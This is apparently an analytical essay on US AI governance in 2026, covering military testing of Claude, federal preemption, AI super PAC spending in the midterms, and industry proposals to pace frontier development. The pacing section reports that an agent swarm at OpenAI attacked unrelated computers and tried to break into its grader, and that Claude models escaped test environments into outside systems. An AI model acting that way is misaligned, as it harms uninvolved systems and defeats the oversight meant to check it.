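| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times | About 30,000 |

A test for dangerous abilities checks whether a model can do something harmful at all, so a few successes are enough to cause concern. Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in three of ten attempts, which rightly worried the British testers. A safety valve with the same success rate would not reach even level 1. An officer also couldn't use the hacking result to estimate how often a model would mistake a bus for a missile launcher in fog.

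Khlaaf and Myers West contrast general tests of AI models with aviation, where regulators approve particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. A traditional safety case is likewise an evidence-based argument that one system is acceptably safe for one use. They object that AI companies write "safety cases" claiming, for example, that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining the terms or giving a failure rate. They also criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which assessed generative AI by its capabilities and was replaced by a unit for rapid experimentation.

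### Has the standard fallen?

The Pentagon's practice is somewhat better than this criticism implies. The California court found that the department and its cloud suppliers tested each new Claude model before using it, with prompts that imitated real tasks. They compared its answers with answers from earlier models and from people. This is closer to testing for a particular use than to a general examination.

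Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard for judging AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Some defence officials disagree. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, argued in 2021 that autonomous weapons might make fewer targeting mistakes than soldiers do, and that the United States had a moral duty at least to find out. The comparison seems fair where a soldier would otherwise make the decision, although a thousand drones running the same model might all make the same mistake on the same day, which soldiers seldom do.

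Researchers who test for dangerous abilities could also reply that they are answering a different question. A government may need to know whether a model can help make a biological weapon before anyone has decided how to use the model, and engineers cannot measure the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened. Even for ordinary software, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish extremely low failure rates. These are good reasons to keep testing for dangerous abilities, but those tests cannot replace evidence that a weapon works.

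Khlaaf and Myers West show more convincingly that the vocabulary changed than that standards fell, since they do not identify a weapon that the Pentagon approved under a weaker threshold. The best support for their worry came later, in Hegseth's strategy of January 2026. He headed one passage "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and held that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. But he lowered the standard by dismissing the language of AI safety rather than using it.

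Anthropic's conduct also fits the paper's account poorly. Anthropic is the sort of company the paper criticises, yet it refused to allow its product to be used in autonomous weapons on the traditional ground that it was not reliable enough. A fair objection is that Anthropic's public statements did not specify an acceptable failure rate. Some military officials are also cautious. The paper quotes the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

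### Weapons outside the definition of catastrophe

Official definitions of catastrophic AI risk tend to leave out governments' own use of AI. California's SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition. The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The exemption is based on the reasoning that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is better suited to regulating warfare. The Act does apply if a police force later uses a military system for civilian work.

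Some of the reasons for this are defensible. A single armed drone kills far fewer people than SB 53's threshold of 50, and the laws of war already govern attacks on civilians. Diplomats had also been discussing autonomous weapons for a decade before the Bletchley summit. But the argument about scale is weak when applied to large numbers of weapons. Swarms could let a small group kill thousands of people without persuading thousands of soldiers to take part, and opposing automated forces could escalate a crisis before their leaders understood it.

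Governments have an interest in leaving military uses out of descriptions of catastrophic AI risk. They can regulate a company that might help a terrorist without restricting themselves, whereas rules on autonomous weapons would bind their own armed forces. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly cover what criminals or an uncontrolled model might do, and the companies have a similar reason to leave out military uses, because armies are their customers.

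Officials also narrow the issue by stressing that humans make the final decision, as the military does in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Khlaaf and Myers West are concerned about these systems even when a human decides, because a person who approves a target may rely heavily on a model's unreliable advice.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the rules and that governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

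Nine days later, an internal Pentagon memo set out plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the department's drone efforts. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for it to begin operating. If both timetables hold, the command will have been operating for about a year before the experts in Geneva finish their draft, though many of its drones may still have human pilots.

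## Federal preemption and AI money in the 2026 midterm elections

While the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over contract terms, AI companies and their investors were fighting over federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The main US laws on catastrophic AI risk came from California and New York. If Congress overrode state rules without writing its own, the largest developers would have almost no binding US legal duties on catastrophic risk.

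### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the Senate version, a state that kept regulating AI would lose access to federal funds, though the amount was disputed. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure was at stake. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said the text held $42 billion of broadband money hostage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also opposed it, in *The New York Times*. As examples of what states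 could regulate, Cantwell cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the idea. They had negotiated over the text for weeks, according to Inside Privacy. When a compromise collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the main sponsor, voted to remove the moratorium.

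Trump then tried to act without Congress. The order he signed on 11 December, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), justifies preemption by citing "a race with adversaries for supremacy". It argues that 50 sets of rules are hard on start-ups and that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, the dangers that California's SB 53 addresses.

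The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" laws, and states with listed laws would lose some broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress that spared state rules on child safety and data centres. The order also directed the commerce secretary to identify laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. Officials could have used that instruction against SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, since both depend on disclosure.

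A president cannot repeal a state law, and the order discouraged few state legislators. *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (The News International, 2026) cites a Future of Privacy Forum count showing that states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. But the bills had become narrower. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed broad measures, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, and that legislators were now writing rules on chatbots for children, AI in the workplace and preventing catastrophe.

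Congress did not settle the matter either. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", but Republicans had tried several times and failed. The privacy group EPIC had contested federal preemption since the order and was still doing so in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

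### Two networks of super PACs

Because the next Congress might decide the question, both sides spent money on the midterms, mainly through super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2025 | Some months later |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; their firm, Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman, $25 million in 2025 | Anthropic, $40 million to an associated nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic researchers |
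| Stated aim | One national framework that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards; state laws stay unless Congress passes a comprehensive law |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

The two positions are closer than one would guess from the spending. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that both networks favour some regulation, including online protections for children. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the second network, called preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passes comprehensive rules. Leading the Future supported the final version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had weakened.

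Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First Action claimed $80 million by the end of June. Donors to Leading the Future's network are easier to check, because super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Public First Action does not have to name its donors, and the public knows of Anthropic's gifts because Anthropic announced them. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced $15.4 million from Public First Action to Jobs and Democracy and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values.

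Anthropic donated to Public First Action on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections. But if the group would have spent other donors' money on public education anyway, Anthropic's donation freed that money for campaigns.

Leading the Future was less open about where its money went. According to an analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which hid the advertisers and consultants it was paying. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC in May that this broke disclosure rules. The network says its methods are legal, and the commission had too few members to rule on the complaint.

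### Lobbying disclosures

Companies that lobby the federal government must also file quarterly reports of their lobbying spending. The yearly totals, in millions of dollars, show how quickly the newer companies increased their lobbying.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | About 3 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | About 3 |
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.4 | About 26 |

Anthropic, which warns about catastrophe more than most of its competitors, increased its lobbying spending about tenfold in two years, as did OpenAI. In 2025, Meta spent more than four times as much as the two combined, though much of that concerned subjects other than AI. Lobbying reports list the bills and topics discussed, but lobbyists do not have to disclose what they asked for. The reports also omit lobbying in state capitals, where companies fought over SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. They give a poor idea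 of Anthropic's total political spending, because its $40 million for Public First Action was about 13 times its 2025 lobbying budget.

### The campaign over Alex Bores

Both networks spent more on the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, than on any other race. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries nationwide, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores.

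AI money funded both sides of the race, although the usual account covers only the industry's effort to defeat a legislator who had regulated it. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Leading the Future's spending against Bores at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, nearly twice as much. (The two figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's, perhaps because Stan includes allied groups.) Bores also had help from Dream NYC, a smaller super PAC whose largest donors were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both worked on AI safety. OpenAI's president had helped fund the campaign against Bores.

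Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and whom Leading the Future had opposed, lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. Lasher had co-sponsored the act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so voters did not choose an opponent of AI regulation.

It is also uncertain whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a campaign group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's group wanted Bores's policies to look popular, but Bores did gain attention, donors and $15 million of supportive advertising after the attacks began. There is no way to know how he would have done without them.

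The attack may also have been meant to deter other legislators from regulating AI. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores warned the spending would have this effect. Such an effect could be invisible in election results if, for example, a state senator in Ohio read about the race and quietly dropped a bill. At least one legislator was not deterred: Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to abandon an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won his race the same day.

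### What voters saw

Most of the networks' advertisements did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found this in Texas and linked it to polls in which most voters were sceptical of the technology and did not want data centres near them. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often avoided the subject. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas, American Mission promoted a Republican "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. Public First's two arms likewise adapted their messages to each party's view of Trump.

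New York was the main exception. News Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* story, describes both sides' advertisements there. Leading the Future attacked Bores by pointing out that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, had once supported him, and asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Although the network wanted lighter regulation, it was presenting itself as the better guardian of safety. Public First said in its advertisement that Bores, a computer engineer, had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written a law to "hold big tech accountable", but did not say what the danger was.

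Neither quoted advertisement mentioned mass death or loss of control, although the RAISE Act is about catastrophic risk. Public First had reason to avoid the subject, because extinction had ranked last among the AI messages that Trippenbach and colleagues tested.

Candidates' own advertisements were more direct about AI, but they also concentrated on present harms. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democrats and their allies using messages about holding technology companies to account in 136 races for Congress or governor. By its count, they had run only two advertisements mentioning "Big Tech" from 2020 to 2024. The most common themes were the cost of living, data centres and political corruption. Some advertisements covered children or insurers that used AI to deny health care, and a few warned of AI's dangers more generally. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against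 large technology companies and wanted Democrats to adopt these messages, so it probably counted generously. Even so, the figures are some evidence against the distraction claim, because they show that present harms had become a routine subject for political advertising three years after the extinction warnings.

Outside the official campaigns, Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to Leading the Future's network, paid lifestyle influencers to post about American leadership in AI, in a campaign that also presented Chinese AI as a threat, according to *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* observes that Public First Action also described itself in a convenient way, claiming to fight "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

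### Why the totals differ

Reports of how much AI groups spent on the midterms vary by tens of millions of dollars.

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker | $72.3 million | Super PACs' reported spending for or against federal candidates, as of 6 November |
| Tech Influence Watch | $79 million | The same kind of spending, across 68 seats, as of 3 November |
| Bloomberg | $110 million | A broader total for AI groups |
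| Public First | Over $63 million | Its own network only |

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) divides the first total into $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted more regulation. The second total, from a project run by the technology writer Molly White, is higher even though it stops three days earlier, so the two trackers must differ over which committees count as AI groups. Several committees are hard to classify, such as You Can Push Back, which was funded by a cryptocurrency billionaire but focused on AI regulation.

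Public First's figure for itself is higher than the tracker's figure for all the groups on its side, probably because the tracker records only spending that super PACs report to the FEC. A nonprofit can pay for advertisements about policy without reporting them to the FEC. Bloomberg's total may include such advertising, the networks' operating costs or spending on state elections. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone into state races by August.

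Readers can also overcount the money by adding figures together. White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* that donations, super PAC receipts and campaign spending are the same money at three stages. When Leading the Future gave $20 million to Think Big, which spent it on advertisements, a careless count could record $60 million.

The AI groups were a small part of the election by any of these totals. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* puts total outside spending on House and Senate races at $3.69 billion, and $79 million is about 2 per cent of that.

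### Safe seats and contested ones

A super PAC can improve its record by supporting candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, therefore separates safe seats from competitive ones. She counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party, and a primary as competitive if its polls were close. Cryptocurrency and AI groups together put 72 per cent of their money into competitive contests. A few days earlier, Sledge had found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The two figures can both be right because White's includes the cryptocurrency industry's $64 million campaign in Ohio, as well as primaries, where the AI groups spent most of their money.

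By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, and only one had lost. In November it spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and by Gage's account lost all three competitive races it entered. The largest was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

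Public First reported winning 10 of its 17 races, a respectable record for a group that took more risks. The table sorts the candidates Gage names and leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Moskowitz | Lost: Graham, Flint, Buckhout |
| Public First | Won: Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | Won: Ricketts. Lost: De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |

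All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so a candidate's party predicted the result far better than the source of the AI money did. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, but few people would interpret his win as a vote for preemption. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won a safe Democratic House seat in San Francisco.

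Other groups opposed candidates to make AI money unpopular. Gage credits two of them, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, with defeating all 11 of their targets. Those 11 targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, and nine of the ten were Republicans. Gage accepts that the money's effect is hard to separate from the national swing.

Each network described the results in its own favour. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans it backed had lost. Leading the Future, which still had about $20 million, said it was committed to several election cycles and looked ahead to 2028. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

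### What the donors wanted and what voters thought

The spending is good evidence of what the donors wanted, since Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave tens of millions of dollars to a group that openly sought a single set of national rules, and Anthropic gave money to a group that defended state laws. But because most voters saw advertisements about Trump, jobs or drug companies, the spending is weak evidence of which description of AI's dangers persuaded them.

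Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. But the poll question combined two subjects, so a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about extinction would have given the same answer. The ballot measures concern buildings, water and power, so they are better evidence of opposition to data centres than of support for laws on catastrophic risk.

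Donors on both sides could claim to be protecting the public from large companies. Leading the Future's supporters make the regulatory capture argument that regulation entrenches incumbents. On this view, Anthropic was funding candidates who would preserve disclosure laws such as SB 53, which burden it less than its competitors. A reputation for responsibility could also win it customers and allies in Congress.

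Anthropic's spending can be read as serving the public interest, since these laws bind Anthropic too and largely spare small newcomers. Public First also spent more on Bores than on anyone else, even though his original bill was much stricter than the final law. If the laws usefully kept newcomers out, OpenAI should have wanted them too, but its president was funding the other side. Anthropic's money could serve both the public and the company, which is consistent with Yandle's theory.

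The evidence of self-interest is clearer for Leading the Future, because investors in AI companies were spending money to reduce the rules on those companies. Moss and Carpenter would call this corrosive capture if the investors had succeeded through improper influence, but the investors had not obtained preemption by December. They may also sincerely believe that state laws will help China. Their names and donations are on record. Public First Action's motives would be easier to judge if it published the same information about the donors it has not named.

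## The 2026 call by AI companies to slow down

Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded opposing campaigns in the midterms, but by election day the heads of both companies had backed slower AI development. Neither had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding rules on how fast his industry could develop AI, and government support for competitors who agreed to slow down together. To critics on the left and the right, this seemed to confirm the claim of regulatory capture. The proposals are specific enough to check who would bear the burden of each one.

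### From the employees' letter to a legislative plan

On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in one country, or everywhere, build AI above a specified level of capability.

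Many signatories were senior, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for the means to arrange a slowdown rather than a slowdown itself, so they gave up little by signing. Jacob Coxon gave up far more in September with his resignation from Anthropic, which made a similar point.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that since about the summer, models had been doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds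 of billions of dollars in damage.

He gave no calculation for that forecast, but the companies have acknowledged incidents of the kind it was based on. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents.

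Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

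*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the call within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which might sell fewer chips in a slowdown, did not.

### What changed between June and November

Amodei had published a longer essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June. He asked for more in the September essay, and for more again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November.

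| | June | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Mandatory tests of models above a computing threshold | Evaluators working inside every frontier company | Both, plus risk assessments whenever training or internal use begins |
| Government power to block a model | Release only | One of two options for slowing progress | Release and training |
| Speed | No limit | Limits agreed among companies, with government support | A legal waiting period and capability thresholds |
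| China | Deny it advanced chips | Seek coordination and keep export controls | The same |

In June he proposed regulating AI like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aeroplane. He thought stronger measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" but did not want to get ahead of the evidence.

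By November he wanted companies to have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to stop a training run if a model's capabilities were outpacing its safeguards. He still opposed a general pause, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable while authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Anthropic's position was very different in 2024, when it objected to a provision of SB 1047 that would have let California act over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. In a footnote to the June essay, Amodei attributes the company's mixed feelings about the bill to the tendency of rules written too early to target the wrong risks. He thought that requirements of very little importance in Anthropic's own safety policy could take 95 per cent of the compliance effort. That is a reasonable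 explanation, and the models did become much more dangerous. But Anthropic was also behind OpenAI in 2024 and ahead of it by September 2026, so its own interest in a slowdown had grown along with the evidence of danger.

An October report claimed that Anthropic had lobbied for a threshold of more than 50 deaths for shutting down a model. Amodei's June summary of the company's proposal contains no such number. According to the summary, officials could act once testing showed "unacceptable risks" in one of the four areas. The figure resembles the one in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers foreseeable harm. A law using that definition would let officials act on a forecast, but a law that made them wait for 50 deaths could not prevent a first catastrophe. The report would be damaging if Anthropic's lobbyists had asked for the second kind of law, but the published proposal does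 not support that reading.

### Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic

The media scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the September plan would leave the industry to police itself. Amodei had cited bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf answers that these supervisors have influence only because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines.

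Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertised junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and its competitors offered top engineers far more. If the AI industry's own backers matched those salaries, the evaluators would depend on those backers. If nobody did, evaluators earning a fifth as much as the company employees they worked alongside would eventually apply for the same jobs. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while earning large fees from Enron. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

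Part of this criticism is unfair to the September essay, in which Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at the other frontier companies. The November plan addresses more of the criticism, because a government agency or licensed testers would examine the models and the state could act on their findings. But licensing testers would not determine who pays them. Banking already has one solution. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, charges them fees but hires its own examiners, so a bank cannot replace an examiner it dislikes.

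An American AI regulator would need capable staff, and the federal testing center had few. The British AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit such people, though it took three years and a lot of money. Until the US government does too, Anthropic's voluntary evaluators are probably better than none, but there is a danger that politicians will treat them as sufficient. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls President Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

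### When competitors agree to stop

The second step of the September plan may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements but condemn a few kinds automatically, including deals between competitors to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause looks much like one of these, because the companies would be promising one another not to develop or release products. Safety might not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by an association of engineers that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

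Felstead tests the problem on a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until the danger was under control. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk.
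- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, a court might accept the arrangement, although one company's failed test would still halt its competitors' work.
- If they sign a formal agreement with one another, a court could condemn it without considering the reasons for it.

Verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause trustworthy, but they would also be evidence of an unlawful agreement. Companies that lost in court could owe three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials approved of the pause.

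In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Critics read this as a request for special treatment. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's appeal for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", and The Patriot Post's conservative column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting to "form a cartel".

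There is a good economic argument for that suspicion. A developer spends enormous sums on a model that its competitors match within months. If all of them agreed to train new models less often, they would save much of that money, and each model would earn revenue for longer. Customers who wanted a better model would not be able to get one from a competitor. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would reassure investors but also raise concerns under competition law.

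Coordination could be made legal without an exemption. Felstead opposes a general exemption and points out that developers would not be conspiring if they obeyed an order from Congress to stop at specified thresholds. A more limited option, from an earlier Lawfare article, is a safe harbour for safety work, modelled on the existing protection for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Companies do face legal uncertainty. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully tell one another, even about attempts to copy their models.

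Amodei's November plan relies on Congress, which counts against the cartel theory, since a cartel would rather set its own limits than have a regulator set them. OpenAI's position is more vulnerable to that charge. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's (summarised in Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). They wanted shared limits on how capable AI could become, to be raised only as safeguards were shown to work, but they gave the government no role and described no means of enforcement. The Sherman Act makes it risky for competitors to share such limits without a law.

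### Who would pay for each rule

The columnist Timothy Carney thinks "capture" is the wrong word because it implies that a public-spirited regulator existed before the companies took control of it. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026), he calls big business the "father of the regulations". An earlier column, *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation* (Carney, 2026), argues that large firms sometimes want to be regulated. Stigler made a similar argument in 1971, and Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), uses Stigler's example of the Civil Aeronautics Board.

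Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The best argument for this is that Amodei drafted rules for a market his company leads, and that the new regulator would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it licensed, so it might come to protect them. But what a rule does matters more than who wrote it, and Amodei's proposals differ a good deal in their effects.

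Mandatory evaluation is the provision that best fits the capture claim. Anthropic already pays for outside evaluators and would spend little more, while a competitor without them would have to start paying for them. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the state to impose Anthropic's existing practices on everyone. The advantage would be mainly over other large companies, because the plan covers only developers at or near the frontier. A newcomer would face the cost only once it got that far, and by then the cost would be small compared with its spending on computing.

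Parekh describes the power to block training runs as close to a licence to train, which would be what Stigler called control over entry. A company with a large safety staff would probably satisfy the regulator more easily. Amodei also preferred capability thresholds to a cap on computing power for research, which would have restricted something Anthropic needs to buy in huge quantities.

Yet the company with the most capable model would usually reach a threshold first, and in 2026 that was often Anthropic. Anthropic would also be giving this power to a government that had forced it to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June and was still defending the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. This makes it less likely that Anthropic aimed to use the state against its competitors. Amodei asked for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Any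 company would want that protection, and Anthropic had more reason than most.

**The waiting period.** How much this costs depends on how much a new model speeds up research. Suppose the new model would make work on its successor *s* times as fast, and the law makes the company wait *w* days before using it that way. The company does *w* days of work at the old speed that it could have done in *w*/*s* days, so it loses

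*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | Loss with a 14-day wait | Loss with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

A company therefore loses little by following the rule while models help only a little with research, but it loses a lot as they take over the research, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest. The calculation leaves out any preparation the company could do during the wait.

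Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself, which applies only when a model advances the frontier. If a law worked the same way, the leader would have to wait while a follower could catch up without waiting, so Anthropic would gain from it only if it fell behind. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so losing 45 days in each generation would use up much of a lead.

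Amodei wants a federal law that leaves states free to go further in most areas and doesn't protect companies from lawsuits just because they comply with it. Anthropic's donation to Public First's network, which defended state laws, is consistent with this. These terms are probably the best answer to Sacks and Carney, because a company hoping to control one friendly regulator in Washington would want that regulator to override the states and the courts.

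The plan as a whole would probably help Anthropic against large competitors with weaker safety programmes, and against Chinese ones through the export controls Amodei still supports. It would slow the company for as long as Anthropic led, and would do little to keep out small firms. An agreed slowdown might still suit all the leading companies by reducing their spending, but only if they could trust outsiders not to catch up.

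The usual objection to a slowdown is that China could overtake the United States. Lifland and colleagues answer that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have less capable American models to copy and weaker algorithms to steal. That would reduce the ground the United States lost, but it would not affect discoveries that Chinese companies make themselves.

### The stock market listing

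Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while Amodei wrote the first of the two pacing essays. The company went public on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising about $81 billion in the largest listing on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day.

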